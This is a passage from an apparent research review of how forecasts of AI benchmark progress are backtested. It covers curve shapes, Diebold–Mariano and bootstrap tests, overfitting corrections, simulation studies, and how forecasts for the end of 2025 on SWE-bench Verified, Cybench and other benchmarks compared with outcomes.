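Adding older data made the forecast worse. In the main analysis, which starts in 2023, the frontier rises by 0.55 index units a year. Including results back to 2019 lowers the rate to 0.42 and makes the forecast from September 2024 undershoot by more. This is some evidence for dropping old results when the pace has changed, though it comes from a single forecast origin.

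They also fitted two straight lines with a bend between them. The bend fell in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster couldn't safely have relied on such a bend when it first appeared, because Ho and colleagues' detector found an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more systematic test of trend shapes. It covers four measures: Epoch AI's capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each:

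- a straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with at most one bend, placed automatically
- a line whose slope rises slowly, with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

The tests used an expanding window, adding one observation at a time. The first forecast origin was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the capability index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI decided in advance that its main error measure would be the root mean squared error on all observations within six months of the origin.

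The two separate lines did best overall on the first three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their trend was about two to three times as steep as that of other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. It may also be because the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the rate of progress hard to detect.

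Epoch AI checked whether the best-performing curves depended on a few results. It removed single observations, or blocks covering a tenth of the data, and counted a curve among the best if it overtook the leader in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves met this threshold for each of the first three measures. The data therefore favour some acceleration but don't establish which form it takes. The broad conclusions were the same across four versions of each dataset, such as one with only record-setting models and one with all the main releases from three large labs.

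The winning method uses information that no forecaster had at the time. The first origins for time horizons and the capability index come before the first reasoning models, so a forecaster would have had no data to fit the second line to and no reason to plan for one. The method also requires knowing whether each future model will be a reasoning model. The time horizons come from version 1.1 of METR's tests, which did not exist until January 2026. These issues matter less for Epoch AI's purpose, which was to find out whether progress had accelerated. As a backtest, however, the analysis shows how well the two lines would have done if someone had known in early 2024 that reasoning models were coming.

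The eight curves do not include a no-change forecast. Such a forecast would probably do badly on these measures, because neither a capability index nor a time horizon has a ceiling to slow its growth, but no one has published the comparison.

An online analysis of the same time-horizon data, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four trend shapes fitted the past equally well but gave very different dates for reaching a horizon of 125 years of human work. The 95% interval was June 2031 to October 2033 for a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, and July 2028 to March 2032 for a quadratic curve. The analysis compared how well the curves fitted past data and did not test their forecasts. It still agrees with Epoch AI's finding that several curves are almost tied, and it suggests that curves that are hard to separate at six months can give dates years apart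 for a distant threshold.

Backtests of time-horizon forecasts also have to handle very long horizons, which METR's tasks measure poorly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, excludes models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend fits. A backtest that applied the same rule to its outcomes would drop the models most likely to have exceeded the trend, making a straight-line forecast look more accurate than it was.

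### One model on newer questions

The backtest with the most forecasting methods has a different target. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum kept each model fixed and forecast its score on questions from a later period. A hospital might want such a forecast before using a model on next year's medical papers. The score changes because the questions change, so it can fall as well as rise. GPT-5.6 did better on newer questions than on older ones in a test about news articles, but worse in a test about scientific citations.

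The main experiment covers 12 datasets whose questions have dates, including patents, court decisions and software vulnerabilities. Thomas and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, six of them also with reasoning mode on, and counted these as 19 models. They divided each dataset by year and by month, and forecast the next period from earlier scores, using at least five years of scores for the yearly test and twelve months for the monthly test. Two datasets lacked good enough dates for the monthly test.

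The comparison covered seven methods. The historical mean weights all past periods equally, which is in effect what a benchmark does when it reports one overall score. Exponential smoothing also averages past scores but gives recent ones more weight. Damped Holt adds a trend that gradually flattens. ARIMA predicts from recent values and recent forecast errors. Chronos-2 is a pretrained time-series model. The last column of the table comes from a separate test that used published results for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that regularly adds new problems. All figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

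| Method | 12 datasets, next year | 10 datasets, next month | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped Holt | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| No change | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

When forecasting the next year, Chronos-2 beat a no-change forecast by only 0.06 points, and every other method did worse than the no-change forecast. When forecasting the next month, all five time-series methods beat the no-change forecast, and Chronos-2 had a skill score of 0.23. Monthly scores are based on fewer questions and are probably noisier, so a method that averages several recent months has an advantage over one that relies on the latest month. Exponential smoothing, which is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet,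 was almost as good as Chronos-2.

On LiveCodeBench, the no-change forecast did best, but it beat the linear trend by only 0.03 points. It beat the historical mean by a large margin, and it still beat it when Thomas and colleagues counted related models as one family, left out any single month, or used only problems published after a model's training data ended.

The forecasting method with the lower error was not always better at picking the best model. In the monthly test, the no-change forecast's error was 20% lower than the historical mean's, but it was worse at picking which model would do best next. Much of the improvement came from correcting errors shared by all 19 models, such as those caused by a month of unusually hard questions, which don't affect which model comes first. With those errors removed, the no-change forecast's error was only 3% lower than the historical mean's, while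 Chronos-2's was 23% lower. Backtests meant to help people choose between models should therefore check the predicted ranking as well as the average error.

The no-change forecast did well here, but that is weak evidence of how well it would predict frontier scores. A fixed model has no built-in tendency to improve, while a frontier score can only stay the same or rise. In a year when labs release many better models, the no-change forecast should be much easier to beat.

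### Which findings recur

More than one study has found that the exact shape of the curve matters less than the choice of data. Erdil and Sevilla found almost no difference between exponential and power-law decay, Zhang and colleagues got most of the benefit of compute data by using crude bands, and Epoch AI could not distinguish between several accelerating curves. All of these tests had short horizons or predicted only the next result, so shape could still matter a great deal for forecasts several years ahead.

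Combining information from several benchmarks also seems to help when each has a short record. It helped on speedruns when the shared model had only three records from each series, and it helped the date-based methods that used PC-1 or Elo as an intermediate step. The compute-based method that used Elo is a clear exception, since it performed poorly.

Trends fitted to data from before late 2024 tended to underpredict later results. Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI both found this, but their findings are not independent, because Epoch AI's index is based on Ho's. METR's time horizons provide some separate support. The mid-2024 rise in mathematics scores that Zhang and colleagues found also fits this pattern, although it began before reasoning models became common.

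Other results rest on one study each. Only Pimpale and colleagues compared release date with compute as predictors of the frontier, using open models over 18 months. Only Epoch AI tested separate trends for reasoning models. The evidence for an advantage of Chronos-2 and exponential smoothing comes only from monthly forecasts of fixed models, and that advantage disappeared on LiveCodeBench.

None of these studies compared a trend forecast with a no-change forecast of an AI benchmark's frontier score six months or a year ahead. Erdil and Sevilla came closest, but their test included only cases where the record improved. We therefore still don't know how much a trend method improves on a no-change forecast at the horizons most forecasters care about.

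## Can a handful of test results separate good forecasters from bad ones?

A handful of results can reveal a very bad forecasting method, but can rarely rank two reasonable ones. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, which scored six methods on record-setting models in three test periods, the best method had a root mean squared error of 8.2 points and the second-best had 9.5. Many of the errors behind such figures share a cause, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent errors would.

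### Why errors come in clusters

Overlapping horizons are one reason a handful of test results can make it hard to separate good forecasters from bad ones. The invented record from the earlier sections allows 13 monthly forecasts at a six-month horizon, but these have only four different scores as outcomes. Seven of the 13 share the same outcome, the 62% that a model reached in month 16, so a method that happens to land near 62% gets credit for it several times.

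One strong model can also set records on several benchmarks at once. Excluding ties, the scores that Pimpale and colleagues list include about 16 new records in the test periods, all set by eight models. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2-72B set four each, so two models account for half the evidence. Nine of the records came from three models released within eight weeks of one another.

Benchmarks also overlap in what they measure. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks. Much of the overlap remained after Zhu removed the trend in release date, with the leading factor's share of the common variation falling from 74.5% to about 60%. A forecaster who accounts for that trend may make errors that are less correlated than the scores, but a model that is unusually good for its date still tends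 to beat the forecast on many benchmarks together.

If n errors are equally noisy and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, six benchmarks are worth 1.7 independent ones. With 0.79, they are worth 1.2.

Models from one lab resemble each other as well, since they often share training data and methods. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, the correlation between coding and science scores is 0.72 across all labs but above 0.87 within each lab that has at least four models. Alibaba set eight of the 16 records in the Pimpale backtest and Meta set five, so another record from either lab adds less information than one from a lab not yet in the data.

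### What a gap of 1.3 points can mean

If the 16 records were independent and the errors roughly normal, the standard error of a root mean squared error would be about 18% of its value, or 1.4 points for the best method. Treating the eight models, rather than the 16 records, as the independent observations raises it to about 2 points. Both figures are larger than the 1.3-point gap between 8.2 and 9.5.

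A single forecast could produce the whole gap between the best method and the runner-up. If the 16 errors were pooled with equal weight, the squared errors would total about 1,076 for the best method and 1,444 for the runner-up, a difference of 368. Missing one forecast by 20 points instead of 6 adds 364. Misses of that size are plausible, since Llama 3 70B raised the record on one benchmark by 21 points.

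This arithmetic is a little too pessimistic, because both methods forecast the same records. If a surprising model makes both miss by 15 points, the surprise adds noise to each error but not to the difference between them. A fair comparison therefore uses the difference between the two errors on each forecast. Pimpale and colleagues don't publish these differences, but a tester can roughly estimate how many are needed. If one method's errors are 1.3 points smaller on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6 points, an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level would require about 170 independent forecasts. Collecting them would take more than 80 years at a rate of one independent test every six months.

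### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists usually compare two forecasters with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic. It divides the average difference between two methods' errors by an estimate of how much that average would vary by chance. The steps are:

1. For each of the n forecasts, subtract one method's loss from the other's. The loss can be the absolute error, the squared error or another score.
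2. Average these differences to get d̄.
3. Estimate the variance of that average as V = (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) / n. Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart.
4. Compute DM = d̄ / √V.
5. Multiply DM by a correction for small samples.
6. Compare the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The horizon h is measured in steps from one origin to the next, not in months. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that the errors of ideal forecasts h steps ahead depend on one another over at most h − 1 steps, so the sum stops at h − 1. With monthly origins and a six-month horizon, for example, the periods that two forecasts cover overlap only if the forecasts were made at most five months apart.

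The correction in step 5 comes from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), who found a factor that makes the test less likely to declare a difference by chance:

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction shrinks the Diebold-Mariano statistic when there are few forecasts to compare. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, applies the correction to samples of 204 to 208 observations on the grounds that they are modest. With 13 forecasts and a horizon of six steps, the correction multiplies the statistic by 0.58, which removes almost half of it.

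The six-monthly backtest of the invented record has three forecasts whose horizons don't overlap, so h is 1 and no covariances are needed.

| Origin | No-change miss | Logit line's miss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| 12 | 21 | 3.3 | 17.7 |
| 18 | 12 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

The average difference is 10.9 and γ₀ is 23.2, so V is 7.7 and DM is 3.92. The correction lowers DM to 3.20, below the 4.30 required for significance at the 5% level with two degrees of freedom. The difference is therefore not significant, even though the line had the smaller error in all three comparisons and its average error was about a third of the no-change forecast's.

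Using all 13 monthly origins appears to solve the problem, until the tester allows for the overlap.

| Origins | Treatment of overlap | Corrected statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 monthly | Ignored | 2.55 | 0.03 |
| 13 monthly | Covariances counted in full, as in step 3 | none | none |
| 13 monthly | Distant covariances given less weight | 1.47 | 0.17 |
| 3 six-monthly | No overlap | 3.20 | 0.09 |

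The second row has no result because the estimated variance is negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this often happens in small samples when forecasts are made several steps ahead. Giving less weight to covariances at longer lags, as the Newey–West method does, guarantees a positive variance, but 13 overlapping forecasts still contain too little information to show whether one forecaster is better.

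Irregular data cause another problem because h has no single value. If the tester places an origin at each release in the invented record, some six-month forecasts overlap with two later ones and others with none, so no fixed number of covariances is right for all of them. The test also assumes that the expected difference between the methods stays the same. On a benchmark that starts near zero, climbs steeply and saturates, one method may be better only during the climb. According to *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024), the test is weak at detecting an advantage that lasts for only part of the sample, and it gets weaker as that part gets shorter.

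*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the Diebold-Mariano test becomes less able to detect a real difference in accuracy between two forecasting methods as successive differences between their errors become more closely related. Beyond a certain point, the test finds differences between equally good methods.

A tester who distrusts the variance estimate can count wins instead. If two methods are equally good, one of them will win all three of three independent comparisons one time in four, and all six of six comparisons one time in 32. Even a method that wins every comparison therefore needs at least six separate windows to reach the 5% level. At a six-month horizon, that takes three years of outcomes, and many benchmarks saturate sooner.

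Diebold's *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* explains that the Diebold-Mariano test was designed to compare forecasts, not the models behind them. For choosing between models, it recommends simpler comparisons that use the full sample. That advice is hard to follow for AI benchmarks, where several curves fit the full record almost equally well. Still, a backtest on a few periods can discard information without giving much protection against overfitting.

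### Resampling models, labs and periods

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty without a formula for the variance. The tester draws results at random from the backtest, allowing repeats, to make a new sample as large as the original. Comparing two methods on thousands of these samples shows how much the comparison varies. Zhu used 2,000 samples to compare two ways of predicting a benchmark score, and kept both methods' errors on each prediction together so that the difficulty they shared would cancel.

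Drawing single scores treats them as independent, which makes the resulting interval too narrow. The tester should instead draw whole groups, so that all four of Llama 3 70B's records, for example, enter the sample together or not at all. Drawing whole labs allows for similarities between a lab's models, and drawing whole periods allows for events that affect every lab. The tester should use the largest group whose members plausibly share a cause, and may need to report intervals for more than one grouping.

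The choice of which unit to count or resample can be easy to miss. Each of Zhu's rows is a configuration, and the same underlying model can appear several times at different reasoning settings, so Zhu's plan included a check with one row per model. Ho and colleagues refitted their capability index 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. The estimated pace of progress had a median of 0.54 index units a year and a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64. This is good evidence that no small set of benchmarks drives the trend, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty from having few frontier models, because the models stayed largely the same across refits.

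Resampling very few groups understates the uncertainty. The three differences in the six-monthly backtest are all positive, so every resample favours the line. The bootstrap's 95% interval for the average advantage runs from 7.4 to 17.7 points, while the t distribution gives −3.7 to 25.6. Three periods allow only ten distinct resamples, and none can include a kind of period that is missing from the record. Resampling eight models is only slightly better, because about one resample in ten would omit both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2-72B, which together account for half of the records.

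Leaving out one lab at a time is easier to interpret. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* does this for its regression that predicts science scores from coding scores. For each of the four labs with enough models, it fits the regression to the other labs and predicts the left-out lab's scores.

| Lab left out | Average miss, in points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.5 |
| Google | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek | 10.6 |
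| Anthropic | 12.4 |

The average error is 9.2 points. When the regression is fitted to all labs at once, its typical residual implies an average error of about 6.5 points, if the residuals are roughly normal. The two figures don't cover exactly the same models, but the gap suggests that fitting to all labs at once understates the error for an unfamiliar lab. Anthropic's error is nearly twice OpenAI's, so the average is a poor guide to any particular lab.

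One way to check a frontier backtest is to remove one lab's models and see whether the same method still wins. Removing Alibaba from the Pimpale data would leave about 11 records, including some set by models that had trailed Alibaba's. Two Llama models would hold eight of them, so the result would then depend mostly on Meta.

### Ten hits out of ten

Interval coverage, the share of outcomes inside the stated ranges, is equally hard to judge from a few results. Suppose ten independent 90% intervals all contain their outcomes. If the intervals' true coverage is 90%, the probability of this result is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it is 80%, the probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The result is about three times as likely at 90% coverage as at 80%, which is mild evidence for the higher figure. At the 5% level, it can't rule out true coverage as low as 75%.

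A few misses are also weak evidence. A forecaster with accurate 90% intervals has about a 7% chance of missing at least three outcomes in ten, and one whose intervals cover only 80% has about a 32% chance. Ruling out coverage below 90% would take 29 hits in a row, and even a forecaster with exactly 90% coverage has less than a 5% chance of achieving that. All of these calculations assume that the outcomes are independent. If the ten intervals are for ten benchmarks on the same date, one strong new model could push most of the outcomes out of range.

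Comparing two sets of intervals is harder still when misses are rare. If neither forecaster misses, a score that penalises both width and misses will rank the narrower intervals higher, even if they are badly overconfident. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that when the expected number of misses is small, every valid test has almost no power. More forecasts therefore help only if they bring more misses. The Diebold–Mariano test appears to have more power, but only because its results consistently favour the narrower intervals, whether or not they are better.

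### Picking the best of many methods

A tester who tries many methods and reports the best will usually report too small an error. Suppose every method has a true average error of 10 points, and chance moves each measured error up or down with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the methods' luck is independent and normally distributed, the winner's expected error falls as the number of methods grows:

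| Methods tried | Expected error of the apparent winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 6.2 |

The winners are no better than the rest. Real methods often resemble one another, which reduces the effect. But every choice of curve, window, starting date and outlier rule adds to the number of methods tried, including those a tester abandons and never mentions.

Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, corrects for this. It tests whether the best of a set of methods beats a benchmark forecast such as no change. The tester shifts every method's average advantage to zero, resamples the results many times, and records the largest advantage that appears by luck in each resample. The best method passes if its actual advantage is larger than most of these. Peter Hansen revised the test in 2005 to make it less sensitive to very poor methods in the set, as *Forecasting*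 recounts. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses a related procedure, the model confidence set, which discards methods that are clearly worse and keeps all those that can't be separated using the data. On a short benchmark record it will often keep nearly every method, which reflects the evidence more accurately than naming a single winner.

David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and co-authors developed another check for investment strategies, the probability of backtest overfitting. The tester divides the results into blocks of time, picks the strategy that did best on half of the blocks, and ranks it against the others on the remaining half. The tester repeats this for every way of choosing half of the blocks. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which the chosen strategy falls in the bottom half of the ranking. A benchmark record with four blocks allows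 only six splits, and the tester picks each winner using only two blocks, so the estimate would be very rough.

Picking the top scorer can also favor overconfident forecasters when outcomes depend on one another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting American politics before an election with even odds. A forecaster who assumes one winner and bases every other forecast on that assumption has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and a better chance of topping the ranking than someone who reports honest uncertainty. Forecasts of many benchmarks can similarly depend on a single event, such as the arrival of reasoning models. The top performer in a backtest of that period may have had a better method, or may just have made a confident guess that turned out to be right.

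In the self-published book *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) tries to apply the financial corrections to forecasts of advanced AI. Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio tests whether a strategy's return relative to its risk exceeds what the luckiest of many worthless strategies would show. Saks builds a similar ratio for AI forecasts, estimates how many model variations were tried for each published forecast, and widens the forecast's interval accordingly. The full method also adjusts for overfitting and regulatory delay.

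Before running the calculation, Saks predicted that the search correction alone would make the interval around Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of artificial general intelligence in 2027 at least 2.3 times wider. The interval grew from four years to 5.1, a factor of 1.285. Saks reports that the prediction failed and attributes the failure to a threshold chosen by intuition, not to the method.

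The result doesn't validate the method either. Aschenbrenner's four-year interval is Saks's reconstruction, and Saks puts the number of variations anywhere from 7 to 189. The calculation centres on a performance ratio that Saks assumes to be 2.5. Saks uses the same value for the forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, so it can't reflect how well each one fits its data. The overfitting adjustment had no effect because there were no outcomes to estimate it from. Saks calls the adaptations speculative, which seems right. The general point about undisclosed searching still holds, but the factor of 1.285 doesn't measure how overconfident the forecast was.

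Keeping a log of every method tried is an easier safeguard, since the reality check uses the errors of all the methods, including those that performed worse. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis and reported the two that failed. Zhu also tuned each prediction method on an inner set of data and measured its error on a separate outer set. Choosing the method again at each forecast origin serves the same purpose in a backtest.

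### Simulation with known truth

In a real backtest, nobody knows which method is better. A tester can measure how often a backtest identifies the better method by simulating records for which the answer is known. The tester chooses a true path of progress, generates scores from it with realistic noise, release dates and gaps, and runs the whole backtest on them. Over a thousand such records, the share in which the better method wins shows the test's power. Repeating the process with two equally good methods shows how often the test produces a false winner.

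Ho and colleagues used this approach to check whether they could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress with their capability index. In one set-up, they generated 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty. They simulated each model's scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores too close to 0% or 100%. They then estimated the index from the remaining scores and fitted two joined lines to the frontier, estimating the point where the lines met from the data. If the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio, they counted it as an acceleration.

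When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half its normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

The 38% false-alarm rate is an average. The method found accelerations in 14% to 54% of runs where the pace had never changed, depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there is a 20% chance beforehand that the pace has doubled, and the method always detects a real doubling, then the chance that an alarm reflects a real doubling is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence. In the real data, they found a bend in April 2024 that fell just short of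 their threshold of a doubled pace.

The simulated data are tidier than real data, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The simulation spreads release dates evenly at random and randomly selects the benchmarks each model is tested on. Real releases cluster, and labs choose what to report. A tester can build both features into the simulation by reusing the real release dates and the real pattern of missing scores, then adding a rule that hides some of the worst results. If a backtest can't reliably identify the better method even in these simulated records, its ranking of methods on the real record deserves little weight.

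## Do backtest results carry over to forecasts made in advance?

Backtest results carry over only in part. Forecasts made about a year ahead for the end of 2025 mostly beat a no-change forecast, but some missed by much more than one would expect from the published backtests. Few such forecasts exist, and most cover the same year.

### Why the past may be a poor sample

A rolling-origin backtest needs a benchmark with enough results for several origins. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, as Ho and colleagues point out. Benchmarks that stayed at 2% for two years or went from 10% to 90% in two releases have almost no frontier points. A minimum-data rule excludes both kinds, although trend lines handle stalls and jumps worst. The benchmarks that remain are mostly those that rose steadily while labs kept reporting them.

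Labs also abandon benchmarks. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI has since estimated, in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. A forecaster may therefore have to switch to a benchmark with a short record just as the old benchmark's record becomes long enough to backtest.

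New benchmarks are usually built to be hard, so their first scores lie on the flat early part of the logistic curve. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from 2% to around 25% within about a month, a jump that no curve fitted to the first scores could have predicted. A backtest on benchmarks whose scores are already rising quickly is therefore weak evidence of how accurate forecasts will be for a new benchmark.

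The results also come from few sources. In Costa's audit, METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements (73%). Sixteen sources contributed, but the record was as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally. If METR's tasks favour the skills that labs are currently training, the same bias affects both the forecasts and the outcomes, and a backtest can't detect it. Costa chose the systems in order to study training compute and time horizons, which made a large share for METR likely, so the exact share means less than it seems to.

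Past data also contain few regime changes. The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues used test windows as short as two months and ended in September 2024, when reasoning models were only beginning to appear. Their real forecasts were for a period when such models dominated, and they warned that the forecasts might be too low for this reason. Even a backtest that included this change would test a method on only one regime change.

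Finally, public records omit models that labs have not announced. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company did not plan to make generally available. Many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. A forecaster relying on public scores in March would have put the top SWE-bench Verified score at about 81%, although Anthropic already had a model that would score almost 94%.

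### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues forecast the following year's best results on MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). Pimpale and colleagues cite this as one of the few earlier efforts to forecast frontier performance instead of average performance.

Two later efforts covered some of the same benchmarks over the same period, so their results can be compared. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated trends to January 2026. AI Digest surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, for their forecasts for the end of 2025. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question.

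| Benchmark | Score shown to survey participants | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, later 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
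| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

The first two forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues assume the best published scaffolds. They also made lower forecasts for their own simple scaffold, such as 55% on Cybench. Leaderboard results come from stronger scaffolds, so scoring these lower forecasts would require running the models of January 2026 in the simple one.

Their RE-Bench forecast is also hard to grade. It extended earlier results from METR, which had made little effort to get the models' best performance, and the outcome covers only five of the seven tasks. The gap of 0.40 therefore reflects differences in setup and tasks as well as faster progress.

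Even so, the misses are larger than expected from the backtest, where Pimpale and colleagues' method had a typical error of 9.5 points. If errors were normally distributed, a 90% range based on that figure would extend 15.6 points either side of the forecast. The SWE-bench outcome is well inside this range, and the Cybench outcome is just outside it. The RE-Bench outcome is further outside, even after scaling the range to that benchmark's higher maximum. One outcome in three is a poor result for a 90% range, although the differences in setup may explain the RE-Bench miss.

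Unlike the published backtests, the survey allows forecasts of the frontier a year ahead to be compared with a no-change forecast. In the next table, the no-change forecast starts from the later values shown to participants. The last column covers only the participants who also gave an 80% range, between 127 and 149 people per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Survey median's miss | No-change miss | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
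|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 too high | 9.2 too low | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 20 too low | 47 too low | 70.0% |
| RE-Bench | 0.03 too low | 0.52 too low | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 12.6 too low | 48.1 too low | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 too low | 16.7 too low | 76.5% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10.1 points on average and the no-change forecast by 30.3, a skill score of 0.67 for the median. The trend forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues also beat the no-change forecast on all three of their benchmarks, though only modestly on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Both people and simple trends therefore did better than the no-change forecast in a year of fast progress.

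The ranges look well calibrated, with an average coverage of 81%, though the OSWorld figure may be based on the outcome that the organisers later revised. But all the forecasters predicted the same five outcomes in the same year, so their forecasts are closer to five tests than to several hundred. If frontier models had improved more slowly or quickly that year, all five figures could have moved in the same direction.

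### Reasons for the misses

Epoch AI read participants' few dozen written explanations and offered two reasons for the Cybench miss. Some participants based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed and didn't extend the trend in scores. Others expected labs to avoid publishing good results, because a high score on hacking tasks would invite scrutiny. Anyone forecasting a public frontier score has to predict what labs will disclose as well as what models can do.

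Failing to extend the trend can't be the whole explanation, because Pimpale and colleagues did extend it and their forecast was only four points above the survey's median. Both forecasts may have been too low partly because little work had gone into getting good results on Cybench. In their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues found that better scaffolds added 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 on Cybench, and they attribute the difference to this lack of effort. If labs then worked harder on such tasks, scores would have risen faster than the earlier trend.

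The Cybench outcome is slightly uncertain. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of the 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those. The full score would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on the missing task, so the uncertainty hardly affects the size of the forecast error.

The survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Participants who gave high forecasts argued that the tasks suited reasoning models, that labs were optimising for the benchmark, and that scores tend to saturate quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the score did not get closer to 90%.

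The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3's result while the survey was open. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the 413 forecasters on the final leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after. Epoch AI reports that the earlier group's median was about 30% too low and the later group's about 10% too high. The combined median of 40% was accurate because the two groups' errors partly cancelled.

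Accuracy on benchmarks also did little to settle larger disagreements. Participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Participants' accuracy on benchmarks did not extend to revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey may explain part of that error.

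### Did SWE-bench Verified reach 90% on time?

Pimpale and colleagues expected agents with the best scaffolds to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI still put the best score at 80.9%. According to a comment in the online discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview*, Claude Mythos Preview's published score on 7 April was 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The best score therefore passed 90% inside the predicted interval and within about a month of the central date.

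Progress was far less steady than the smooth curve behind the forecast. The frontier rose from 71.7% at the end of 2024 to 80.9% at the end of 2025, a gain of 0.51 logits. It then rose another 1.29 logits, to 93.9%, in little more than four months. A forecaster who extended the 2025 pace on 1 January 2026 would have predicted 90% for the middle of 2027. That prediction would have been over a year too late, despite using a year more data than the original forecast.

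The RE-Bench date also fell within its forecast interval, but the interval was so wide that this is weak evidence. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro's result passed that level by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date. Pimpale and colleagues computed their date distributions by resampling the data, which shows how much the fit depends on particular models but can't account for a change of regime that is absent from the data.

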